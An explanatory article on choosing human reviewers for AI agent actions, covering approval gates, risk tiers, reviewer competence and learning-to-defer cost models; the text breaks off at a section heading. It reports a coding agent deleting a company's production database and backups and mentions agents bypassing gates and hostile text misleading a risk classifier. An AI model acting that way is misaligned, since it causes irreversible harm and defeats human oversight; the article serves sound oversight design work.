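# Deciding which human should review which AI agent action

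## Agent actions, approval gates and the choice of reviewer

Human review of AI agent actions means that a person approves or rejects a step before an AI system carries it out. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition of an AI agent. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provisionally defines one as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other programs or sending messages to other agents. Most current agents are built around a large language model working in a loop. The model reads the task, issues a tool call (a structured request to run a particular function with particular inputs), reads the result and chooses the next call, until the task is finished.

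An agent action is a step that an agent proposes to take, such as running a command, changing a permission or making a payment. An agent told to speed up a slow web page might read forty files, edit two of them and then propose a command that alters the live customer database. Reading the files is harmless, and a programmer can undo the edits. The command could permanently destroy records, so a company may want a person to review it before it runs. Many capable employees can't recognise a dangerous database command, so the company has to choose a reviewer who can.

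### How a gate holds an action

An approval gate holds an action until a person or system approves or rejects it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) places the gate in a software layer between the agent and its tools, so that it works even when the agent misbehaves. The layer checks each tool call against written rules. It can allow the call, block it, sanitize it before letting it through (for example, by removing confidential text or capping a number), or escalate it to a human. When it escalates a call, it pauses the agent, shows the reviewer the proposed action and its context, and then resumes the agent according to the reviewer's decision. The gate covers only calls that pass through this layer, so an agent that can reach a database by another route can bypass it.

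The pause for approval can last minutes or hours. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes one way to build it. The workflow issues a one-off code, stops, and sends the code to an approval application. The reviewer decides there, and the application returns the code with the decision, which restarts the workflow or ends it. AWS recommends showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences along with the action itself, because a reviewer who sees only the command can do little more than a perfunctory review.

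Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that the gate is the easy part, because software kits for building agents already include a way to pause for approval, and that the hard part is judging which actions to stop. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran three applications 50 times each on their prototype, using a script instead of a human reviewer to approve every action. The runs showed that the gate intercepts and records actions, but they could not show whether a human reviewer would have judged those actions correctly.

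### Three decisions inside one gate

The common phrase "human in the loop" covers three separate decisions: whether an action needs review, who reviews it, and what happens if nobody answers. A router is the rule or model that makes the first two.

Designers have focused mostly on whether an action needs review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) presents the approval gate as a sequence of rules. Deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules permit low-risk ones, and the rest go to a human. The pattern sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, but it does not distinguish between human reviewers.

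By default, the product's set-up often determines who reviews an agent's actions. AWS distinguishes interactive applications, in which the person using the agent also approves its actions, from workflows with separate reviewer roles. In an interactive application, a developer may approve database commands, network permissions and cloud spending, regardless of how much they know about each.

When companies do write rules about reviewers, the rules can be coarse. After an interruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, rejected press reports that blamed AI, and introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. That rule requires a second person but doesn't specify what they must know. A rule based on seniority would be a little more specific. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an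 Amazon executive planned to make senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, though Amazon told Rogelberg that it has no such requirement. Seniority would still be a rough guide to what a reviewer knows, since an engineer with twenty years on a shopping site may never have configured a payment system.

There needs to be a rule for when nobody answers, or the agent stalls. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a secondary reviewer or to management, or the system falls back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. However, blocking an urgent repair during an outage lets the outage continue. Passing the request to someone else again raises the question of who should review it, because a colleague who is awake at three in the morning may know nothing about the system.

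### More actions than people can read

Agents take too many actions for people to approve them all, so an organisation has to decide which ones to review. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, over roughly eight months. The logs hold about 430,000 tool calls in some 4,300 sessions. The average session contained 101 calls and the median 25, while the top one per cent ran past 1,438. A user request set off about 11 calls on average and took 4.3 minutes to complete, or about one call every 24 seconds. A reviewer who gave each call ten seconds would need 17 minutes for the average session and about four hours for a session of 1,438 calls. The developers were researchers logging their own work, and many of the calls only read files, so the figures overstate how much anyone would want to review.

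Agents are also taking more actions worth reviewing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracked downloads of tools built for agents and found that the share of tools that act on outside systems, rather than read or analyse, rose from 24% to 65% by late 2025.

Evidence from deployed agents suggests that people already supervise selectively. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents and found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic says one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. These percentages are rough because a Claude model classified the calls and Anthropic could not see any further review by its customers. If the 0.8% held for the sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, the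 average session would contain about one irreversible action among a hundred others.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers had been facing dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. In a study, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts. The company then made an automated check (a rule or model that approves or blocks an action without a person) the default on most of its subscription plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

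In May 2026, researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore and reached a consensus that includes ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The principle on human oversight also accepts that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It calls for human decisions at defined points, which organisations should choose by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between those points, people can monitor the agent as it works, review actions in batches or use other AI systems to help check them, and organisations can loosen approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. The principle covers when and how people should intervene but leaves organisations to choose who does so. That choice matters more when people approve only selected actions than when they approve all of them, because the few that still reach a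 person are the ones most likely to do lasting harm.

### What a risk tier settles

The common way to choose those points is to sort actions into risk tiers. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has three:

| Tier | Which actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous (run) | Low-risk and reversible | The agent proceeds |
| Notify | Medium-risk | The agent proceeds and an operator learns of it |
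| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | The agent waits for explicit human approval |

An automated check first removes agent output that plainly violates policy, so people see mainly the ambiguous cases. The boundaries between tiers are a matter of choice, and AWS draws them differently in different documents. Its companion guidance on critical decisions lets agents read data freely but calls for one reviewer's approval even for low-risk changes, with stricter approval for financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders. AWS also warns against using a language model to sort requests by risk if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because hostile text could cause the model to label a dangerous request as low-risk. It prefers fixed rules based on the type of action and warning signs such as an unusual hour or location.

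An action's tier determines whether it needs review, but not who should review it. Deleting a customer table and paying a new supplier both belong in the approve tier because they are consequential and hard to reverse, but judging them takes different knowledge. AWS lets an organisation require several reviewers for the riskiest operations and tells it to log each reviewer's identity, but neither measure establishes that any of the reviewers can judge the action.

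### Catch rate and false-rejection rate

Comparing reviewers requires a measure of how well each one judges. Two rates are enough for a start:

- catch rate = dangerous actions the reviewer rejects ÷ all dangerous actions the reviewer sees
- false-rejection rate = safe actions the reviewer rejects ÷ all safe actions the reviewer sees

A reviewer's catch rate and false-rejection rate need to be considered together, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate and a false-rejection rate of 100%. Measuring either rate also requires a right answer about which actions are dangerous, and reasonable people may disagree about borderline ones. The same rates can be used to assess an automated check.

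Allowing a harmful action can do far more damage than rejecting a harmless one. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent needed only a single request to the company's cloud provider. Rejecting a harmless request would probably have delayed someone by a few minutes. Needless rejections add up, and frequent pointless alarms wear reviewers down, but people can usually recover from each one.

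Turan puts numbers on the asymmetry for an automated guard that either allows an action or escalates it. Allowing an action that should have been blocked costs 50, allowing one that merely needed approval costs 5, and escalating a safe action costs 1. Turan chose these values and did not measure them, and acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio drives one of the main results, a guard that minimises cost by escalating almost everything. Applied to a reviewer, the same ratio gives a simple formula. If a share *p* of the actions is dangerous, a reviewer with catch rate *c* and false-rejection rate *f* has an average error cost per action of

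50 × *p* × (1 − *c*) + 1 × (1 − *p*) × *f*

The first term is the penalty for missed dangers, and the second is the penalty for needless rejections. An organisation with different stakes would replace the 50 and the 1 with its own figures.

### An invented company

A running example makes the effect of the choice visible. The company and all its figures are invented. Its agents propose database changes, access grants (giving a person or program permission to use a system) and payments. Three employees can review these actions, and the company also has an automated check. Their catch rates are:

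| | Database changes | Access grants | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database engineer | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Security engineer | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Finance officer | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Automated check | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The human reviewers and the automated check all have a false-rejection rate of 5%. Real reviewers would also differ in this rate, since some people reject whatever they do not understand and others approve it. Because the rate is held equal here, the better reviewer for a given kind of action is simply the one with the higher catch rate.

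Suppose the agents propose 100 dangerous actions of each kind. If one employee reviewed everything, the database engineer would stop 140 of the 300, the security engineer 155 and the finance officer 100. The automated check alone would stop 160. A company that put any one of these employees in charge of every approval would therefore be less safe than with no human reviewer, even though it could truthfully say it had a human in the loop. Sending each action to the specialist in its field would stop 240. The number of needless rejections is the same in all of these cases.

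Turan's costs give a similar result for a single kind of action. If one payment in a hundred is dangerous, the formula gives an average cost per payment of about 0.17 for the finance officer and about 0.45 for the database engineer. Needless rejections account for 0.05 of each.

Most managers would find the right specialist in this company by job title, but job titles help less when that specialist is away. The automated check catches 60% of dangerous database changes, compared with 45% for the security engineer, who seems the natural stand-in when the database engineer is on holiday.

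## What makes a person qualified to review an action

A person is qualified to review an agent's action when they are competent to judge that kind of action, have the authority to stop it, are independent of whoever wants it done, and have enough time and information to judge it. A database engineer who understands a proposed change would still be a poor reviewer if a colleague could overrule every rejection, if the change belonged to the engineer's own overdue project, or if the request showed one line of code and expired after ten seconds. Whether someone qualifies also depends on the action and the moment. The same engineer can meet all four conditions for a planned database change and fail two of them for the same change during an outage.

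### Four conditions that can each fail alone

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring a system and intervening in it. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires that a workable intervention exists at that moment and that the overseer is able to act, which takes permission, skill, willingness and an accurate grasp of the situation.

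Suppose an agent at the invented company proposes to give a contractor administrator access to the payroll system. The approval screen has to show that the contractor leaves on Friday. The reviewer has to notice the date and know that an administrator can create other accounts that would still work on Monday. They also need the authority to refuse, the nerve to do so when a senior colleague made the request, and an approval gate that blocks the access until they answer.

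Gaube and colleagues touch on a reviewer's interest in the outcome when they ask organisations to document overseers' intentions, and when they warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes independence a condition in its own right. The article concerns software that AI models write, defend and test, and it pairs each condition for effective human review with an indicator that an organisation can check. Ghanem lists seven conditions, which fit under the four used here:

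| Condition | What Ghanem requires | How an organisation can check |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task without AI help and keeps in practice | Catch rate on planted faults, without AI help |
| Competence | The reviewer stays vigilant | Catch rate over time; rejections compared with the machine's known error rate |
| Authority | A tested way to halt the system before harm occurs | Time taken to halt it in drills |
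| Independence | The reviewer does not belong to the team that builds or runs the models | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest |
| Independence | The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the machine's | Share of decisions with such a record; how often the two disagree |
| Time | The decision can wait as long as a competent reviewer needs | Typical review time against the time available; length of the queue |
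| Information | The reviewer sees the evidence, its origin, the machine's uncertainty and the limits on what it may do | Missing fields in the record of decisions |

Comparing a reviewer's rejections with the agent's errors can reveal that the reviewer has stopped reading. If 2% of the actions that reach a reviewer are dangerous, and the reviewer has approved all of the last 500, about ten dangerous actions have probably gone through.

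Both works are conceptual. Ghanem draws the conditions from earlier research and reports no new experiment. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on four cases: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Neither work measures whether reviewers who meet the conditions catch more errors. The reason to keep the conditions separate is that each can fail while the others hold.

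An agent might propose deleting a column of customer records because it appears unused. A finance officer with full authority, enough time and no stake in the change would catch only 10% of dangerous database changes, while the database engineer would recognise 80%. But if the database engineer can only advise, and a manager overrides half of the sound objections, the company stops only 40%. It would stop 45% by giving the security engineer a binding veto instead. A database engineer who asked for the clean-up and promised it by Friday also has a reason to interpret the evidence in favour of deletion. Even an engineer with no such stake will approve the deletion if the request doesn't mention that a monthly billing report uses the column.

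Strength in one condition can't make up for the absence of another, so averaging the four would hide the failures that matter most. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) proposes a similar rule for assessing people who work with AI, where a high score in one area does not offset a failure in another. Verí says the design still needs validation.

### Independence from the agent

A reviewer may have no stake in an action and still repeat the agent's mistake, either because both find the same situations hard or because the reviewer has absorbed the agent's reasoning. Ghanem describes this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 for separately written versions of the same program. For a situation *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the agent proposes something dangerous, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the reviewer misses it. Across all situations, the share of proposals that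 are dangerous and get past the reviewer is

average of *b*(*x*) × *t*(*x*) = (average of *b*) × (average of *t*) + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when the reviewer tends to miss dangers in the same situations in which the agent tends to create them.

Suppose half of an agent's proposals are routine and half are unusual. The agent proposes something dangerous in 1% of routine cases and 9% of unusual ones, and the reviewer misses 10% of the dangers in routine cases and 50% in unusual ones. Multiplying the averages, 5% and 30%, gives an expected 1.5% of proposals that are dangerous and missed. The true figure is 2.3%, because most of the dangers arise where the reviewer is weakest. Ghanem divides the true figure by the expected one to get a coincident-failure ratio, here about 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that agent and reviewer fail independently. This reviewer would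 catch 70% of dangers if they were spread evenly across both kinds of case, but catches only 54% of the dangers this agent produces.

Ghanem hypothesises that the order in which a reviewer sees information also affects the ratio, and leaves this for future experiments to test. He wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, and cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs of this kind reduced over-reliance on AI. AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning along with the action. An approval screen could do both by first showing the action, the evidence and the likely consequences, then showing the agent's reasoning once the reviewer has recorded a judgement.

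### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of the human tendency to over-rely on automated output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

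Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give those people the support they need. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two such reviewers to verify a match separately before the organisation acts on it.

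None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The leasing industry federation Leaseurope reports the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

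The two articles directly address competence and authority, and they cover much of the information a reviewer needs. They do not require an overseer to be independent of whoever wants the decision made, set a minimum time for a decision, or specify how much competence is enough. Gaube and colleagues point out that such criteria are hard to turn into a compliance test. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under these rules, but one that edits a shop's website ordinarily would not. Company policy therefore still determines who reviews the actions of most coding agents.

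### The user who launched the agent

In interactive products, the person who launched an agent usually approves its actions. That person knows what they asked for and can often stop the agent at once, but they also want the task finished. Gaube and colleagues accept that one person can be both user and overseer. Ghanem sets a stricter condition, that the reviewer be separate from the team that builds or runs the models. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and overrides its mistakes. This is a favourable case because a radiologist can read the scan without the tool, whereas many people who launch agents could not do the agent's task themselves.

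For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise software agents. The interviews lasted about an hour each. Sixteen of the developers used agents several times a week, and thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

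The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, they set limits on what it could do, such as a list of things it must never delete. They planned with the agent, often breaking the work into small pieces they could test separately. A few watched the agent run, though most rarely did. Afterwards they reviewed what it had produced, the kind of oversight they discussed most. They reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

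Thorough review took so long that the developers relied on four shortcuts. They assumed that the agent's plan matched what it had done, that its code was correct if it passed the tests, and that a quick skim would reveal problems. They also trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

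Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and was reassured when they agreed. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Ghanem cites a 2026 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues that tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Code from different models failed the same tests far more often than if the failures had been independent.

The first three shortcuts trade some accuracy for speed. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar work is more worrying, because the reviewer checks less carefully where they are least able to spot a mistake. The developer who shipped the Go feature had authority over it, could see all the code and took the time to read it, but lacked the competence to judge it. The interviews record what developers said about their own habits, so they don't measure how often such shortcuts let errors through. Most of the developers also worked for one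 company and gave their agents small tasks, which are easier to check than larger ones.

The user who launched an agent is the best judge of whether an action matches their request, and they can reasonably approve an action that affects only their own work and that they could undo. If an action could harm other people or systems, someone else should confirm that it is safe, especially when the user is working outside their own field.

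### Owners, powerless experts and managers

Less obviously, a file's owner may have the authority to approve a change without understanding the code. A programmer who wrote a payment module four years ago and has worked elsewhere since may still have the right to approve changes to it, even if their knowledge is out of date. Agents add a new version of this problem, because people now become the recorded authors of code they did not write. One developer in the interviews described their understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level" and had struggled to change even a font size. An owner like this may never have understood the file. They should either study the code before approving a risky change or pass the review to someone who has worked with it recently.

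An expert who can comment on an action but not block it meets every condition except authority. Gaube and colleagues warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it creates an illusion of control. The simplest remedy is to give the expert a binding veto over actions in their field. Another is to pair the expert with a manager who can block actions, so that together they meet all the conditions. This works only if it is clear which of them decides what. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk of diffused responsibility, in which each overseer may leave the problem to the other.

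A manager who approves an action outside their field has the authority to approve it but lacks the competence to judge it. Ghanem separates the operator, who approves individual actions and must be competent at the task, from the accountable owner, who sets policy, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome. A manager can decide whether the company will tolerate an hour of downtime, but an engineer has to judge whether a particular command is likely to cause one. If the approval form has one signature for both decisions, the manager's acceptance of the risk can be mistaken for a technical review that nobody carried out. Ghanem argues that an operator who lacks the competence, information or time to judge an action "is not oversight", and that organisations should not count such a person as a safeguard.

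### Code ownership

The most direct way to establish a reviewer's competence is to measure it, for example by planting test cases with known right answers in their ordinary work. Without such measurements, an organisation has to rely on signs of competence it already has, such as who owns the code, who has reviewed similar work, who is senior and who says they can do the review.

Many software teams keep a code ownership file, which lists the people who must approve changes to each part of the code. Teams can also infer ownership from the record of past changes. The simplest measure in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (Hajari, Malmir and colleagues, 2023) is a person's share of all past changes to the files under review, regardless of when those changes happened. If one programmer made 100 changes to a file, the last one 500 days ago, and another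 made five, the last one ten days ago, this measure gives the first programmer 95% of the ownership. WhoDo, a method from Microsoft, divides each person's number of changes by the days since their latest one. On that calculation the first programmer scores 0.2 and the second 0.5, so the person who has worked with the current code ranks higher. The full method also counts past reviews and work in the same folders, and lowers the scores of people who already have many reviews open.

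Hajari and colleagues tested several such methods on records of more than 80,000 reviews from five software projects. In each simulated review, they replaced one real reviewer with the method's first choice, then tracked who would have gained knowledge of which files. Choosing reviewers by ownership concentrated knowledge in a small group of core developers, which left more files at risk if one of them quit.

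Their own method, SofiaWL, chooses an expert with a light workload when enough people already know the files. When too few do, it chooses someone who is likely to stay on the project and would learn from the review. In the simulations it raised reviewers' expertise by 3%, reduced the concentration of work by 12% and cut files at risk by 28%. Expertise here means familiarity with the files, so the 3% gain may not mean more defects caught. A company that adapted the method to agent actions would also need to keep learners away from dangerous actions or have them review those alongside an expert.

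### Past reviews and Meta's field trials

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised trials of ways to recommend reviewers, run on Meta's own engineers. Normally, when an engineer writes a code change, the software suggests reviewers, and the engineer can pick from the list or name someone else.

| Trial | Size | What changed | Main result |
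|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | 82,000 code changes | A new model ranked reviewers by their past activity and familiarity with the author | One of the top three suggestions took part in 73% of reviews, up from 59% |
| Winter 2023 | 28,000 authors | The list favoured less busy reviewers | The top suggestion's recent workload was 18% lower; that person took part in the review about 5 percentage points less often |
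| Spring 2023 | 12,500 authors | When an author named only a team, the software also assigned one of the top three people at random | Changes spent 11.6% less time in review |

The system that Meta replaced in the first trial relied heavily on who had written the lines being changed, and engineers complained that it suggested people who had moved to other projects. In the new model, the number of past changes a candidate had made to the files accounted for only 5% of the predictive weight. The time a candidate had spent looking at the same author's earlier changes accounted for 34%, and the number of reviews they had been asked to do accounted for 31%. Engineers at Meta can resign from a review they feel unqualified to do, but those resignations carried no weight in the model.

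Knowledge of the code may still be important, because none of Meta's three trials measured how many defects the reviewers caught. The model predicts who will carry out a review, and a suggestion counted as accurate if the suggested person then commented on the change or acted on it. Meta also checked how long reviewers spent on each change, to guard against careless approval, and found no significant difference in any of the trials.

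Past reviews are therefore a better guide to who is available and willing than to who is good at reviewing. A model that learns from them will favour people who already review a lot, and will repeat other habits in the record. Rigby and colleagues cite a Google finding that authors choose men as reviewers more often than women, a bias that recommenders then learn. Familiarity with the author may help a reviewer understand a change, but an approval gate that relied on it to route requests could send each user's requests to the colleague most used to approving them.

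The second trial shows that results can depend heavily on people correcting a recommendation. A simulation on past reviews had predicted that favouring less busy reviewers would cut the top-suggested reviewer's workload by 73% and make the top suggestion 21 points less accurate. Both effects were much smaller in practice because authors passed over unsuitable candidates. They chose the top suggestion for about 20% of changes, down from 30%, and looked further down the list for someone with more experience. A gate that assigns reviewers automatically removes this correction. Letting the agent's user choose the reviewer would restore it but make the review less independent, since the user has an interest in finding someone who will approve the action. Letting the assigned reviewer decline would keep some of the benefit without that conflict of interest.

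The third trial supports naming an individual reviewer even when a whole team is qualified. Rigby and colleagues attribute the faster reviews to a weaker bystander effect, the tendency of people in a group to assume that someone else will act. An agent action sent to a shared inbox could stall because of this effect.

### Seniority and self-assessment

A rule requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denies having, would have made seniority the test of competence. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, quoted a briefing note for a meeting about outages in Amazon's retail business. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of recent incidents. Tom's Hardware reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had told staff the rule was already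 in force.

Amazon told Fortune (2026) that the meeting was a routine weekly one. It said in a blog post that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of an internal document for the meeting, reported that someone had removed a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. An executive may have proposed a rule that the company never adopted, but the published accounts do not settle the matter. Amazon is therefore not a reliable example of a company that requires senior sign-off.

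Such a rule might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon did link to AI. According to the company, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior reviewer would have caught the mistake only by knowing the page was outdated or checking it against the live system. Recent work on that system would probably have helped more than seniority. Long experience does not guarantee careful checking either. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that both experts and novices become complacent about automation that is usually right, and that training does little to prevent this.

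Asking people how competent they are is even easier, but the little evidence available suggests that their answers are a poor guide. Verí pooled three studies in which people rated their own knowledge of AI and also took a test of it. The correlation was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), so self-ratings accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. In one of the studies, of 514 adults, test scores had a correlation of 0.58 with another objective test but only 0.04 with self-ratings, which suggests that a faulty test does not explain the weak correlation with self-ratings.

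All three studies came from a single research programme and concern general knowledge of AI. Database engineers may judge their own skill with databases more accurately, because they find out when their changes fail. Among the measures that Verí reviewed, no validated test of individuals covers all the skills needed to supervise agents, including limiting permissions, recovering from errors and keeping review separate from authorship.

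Self-assessment may still be useful when a reviewer says they aren't qualified. If they are wrong, the company loses a few minutes finding someone else, whereas it could lose a database if an overconfident reviewer approves the wrong action. A gate can therefore let reviewers decline without penalty, but require better evidence than their own word before sending them high-risk actions.

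## When to hand a decision to a person at all

A review takes a person's time, and sometimes the automated check is more accurate than the reviewer. At the invented company, for example, the check catches more dangerous database changes than the security engineer does. Deferral means handing a decision from the automated check to a reviewer. Learning to defer means training a router on examples of when the check and the reviewer are right. The simplest version has one check and one reviewer, and methods for choosing among several reviewers build on it.

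### From the reject option to learning to defer

In 1957 Chow worked out when a character-recognition machine should decline to answer, an idea now known as the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the modern form of Chow's rule. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and *c* for declining, the machine should answer only when its confidence is above 1 − *c*. For example, if *c* is 0.2, it should answer only when its confidence is above 80%.

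Missing a dangerous action usually does far more harm than blocking a safe one, so an approval gate needs a separate threshold for each mistake. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) defines each threshold as the loss from declining to decide divided by the loss from the mistake. Suppose the invented company assigns a loss of 100 to a missed danger, 2 to a needless rejection and 0.5 to a review. The gate should approve a change by itself only if the chance of danger is below 0.5 ÷ 100, or 0.5%. It should block a change by itself only if the chance that the change is safe is below 0.5 ÷ 2, or 25%, and send all other changes to a person.

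Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining a case, regardless of who takes over. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, which accounts for that person's strengths and weaknesses. In the paper's example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under the reject option, the model would pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The paper proves that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer does equally well on every case.

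The researchers tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using a second model to simulate the human reviewer. In one test, the simulated reviewer had information that the first model lacked, but the researchers reversed 30% of its answers for one group, such as younger defendants. That made the reviewer less accurate overall than the model. The best combination of the two was still more accurate than either alone, because the router sent the reviewer more cases from the group it judged well. Real reviewers' mistakes are rarely concentrated so clearly in one group, so a router would have more trouble finding the pattern.

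### The combined loss and the optimal rule

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote one loss for the machine and the reviewer together:

*L* = average of (1 − *r*) × [machine wrong] + *r* × [reviewer wrong]

Here *r* is 1 if the router defers and 0 if it doesn't, and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore the share of final decisions that are wrong, whoever made them. The router minimises it by deferring when the reviewer is at least as likely as the machine to be right about that case.

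A person can beat even the best possible model because they may have information the model doesn't. A database engineer, for example, might have heard at lunch that a colleague is halfway through moving a table. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, show that this advantage also makes routing harder, because the router may be unable to learn where the person is better when the person relies on information it never receives. The router can learn that the engineer usually judges changes to large tables well, but not that today's conversation matters for one of them.

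Counting mistakes equally would be a disaster at an approval gate. If 5% of actions are dangerous, approving everything is right 95% of the time. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, set out the cost-weighted rule for a single fallible reviewer, which is to defer when

(chance the machine is wrong) × (cost of that mistake) > (cost of a review) + (expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes)

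### The database engineer against the automated check

Suppose 5% of the database changes that agents propose at the invented company are dangerous. Both the automated check and the human reviewers reject 5% of safe changes, as before. The average costs per change are:

| Who decides | Missed dangers | Needless rejections | Review | Total | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.10 | 93% |
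| Database engineer | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 94% |
| Security engineer | 2.75 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 3.35 | 93% |
| Nobody: approve everything | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 95% |
| Nobody: block everything | 0 | 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 | 5% |

The check misses 40% of dangers, for an expected loss of 100 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 2.00 per change. The database engineer misses 20%, which reduces the loss by 1.00, or by 0.50 after counting reviewing time. The security engineer would be a worse choice than the check even if reviewing took no time.

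The break-even point follows from the same figures. Needless rejections cancel out because both sides make equally many, so a review pays for itself when

100 × 0.05 × (reviewer's catch rate − check's catch rate) ≥ 0.5

A reviewer has to catch at least 70% of dangerous changes, 10 percentage points more than the check catches. A reviewer who also rejects more safe changes needs a slightly larger lead. Rejecting 15% of them instead of 5% adds 0.19 to the expected loss per change, which raises the required lead to about 14 points.

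The lead a reviewer needs depends heavily on how common dangerous changes are. If only 1% of changes were dangerous, the reviewer would need a lead of 50 points over the check. The check already catches 60%, so even a perfect reviewer would lead by only 40 points and would cost more than they saved. The database engineer, who leads by 20 points, is worth consulting only when more than 2.5% of changes are dangerous. This is a strong argument for sorting actions by risk before sending any to a person, since the same engineer can be worth consulting on one group of changes but not on another.

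If the check can estimate the chance of danger for each change, the company can compare the average costs of approving the change, blocking it and asking the engineer. At a 3% chance of danger, approval costs 3.00 on average, blocking 1.94 and the engineer's review about 1.20. At 10%, the review costs about 2.59 because the engineer misses some dangers, while blocking costs only 1.80. The review costs least when the chance of danger is between about 0.75% and 6.4%. Hu's thresholds, which are calculated for a perfect reviewer, would have sent the engineer every change with a chance of danger from 0.5% to 75%.

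Learning to defer gives each decision to either the machine or the person, but a gate can also require both to approve. Nalisnick and colleagues use the term "combination" for the broader approach of merging the two answers. If the engineer reviewed only the changes that the check had approved, and the two made mistakes independently, the company would miss 8% of dangers and pay about 1.05 per change, much less than with either alone. But if the check also missed every danger that the engineer missed, the cost would be about 1.65, slightly more than for the engineer alone. The company should therefore measure how much their mistakes overlap before it pays for both.

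### Why a router needs a stand-in loss

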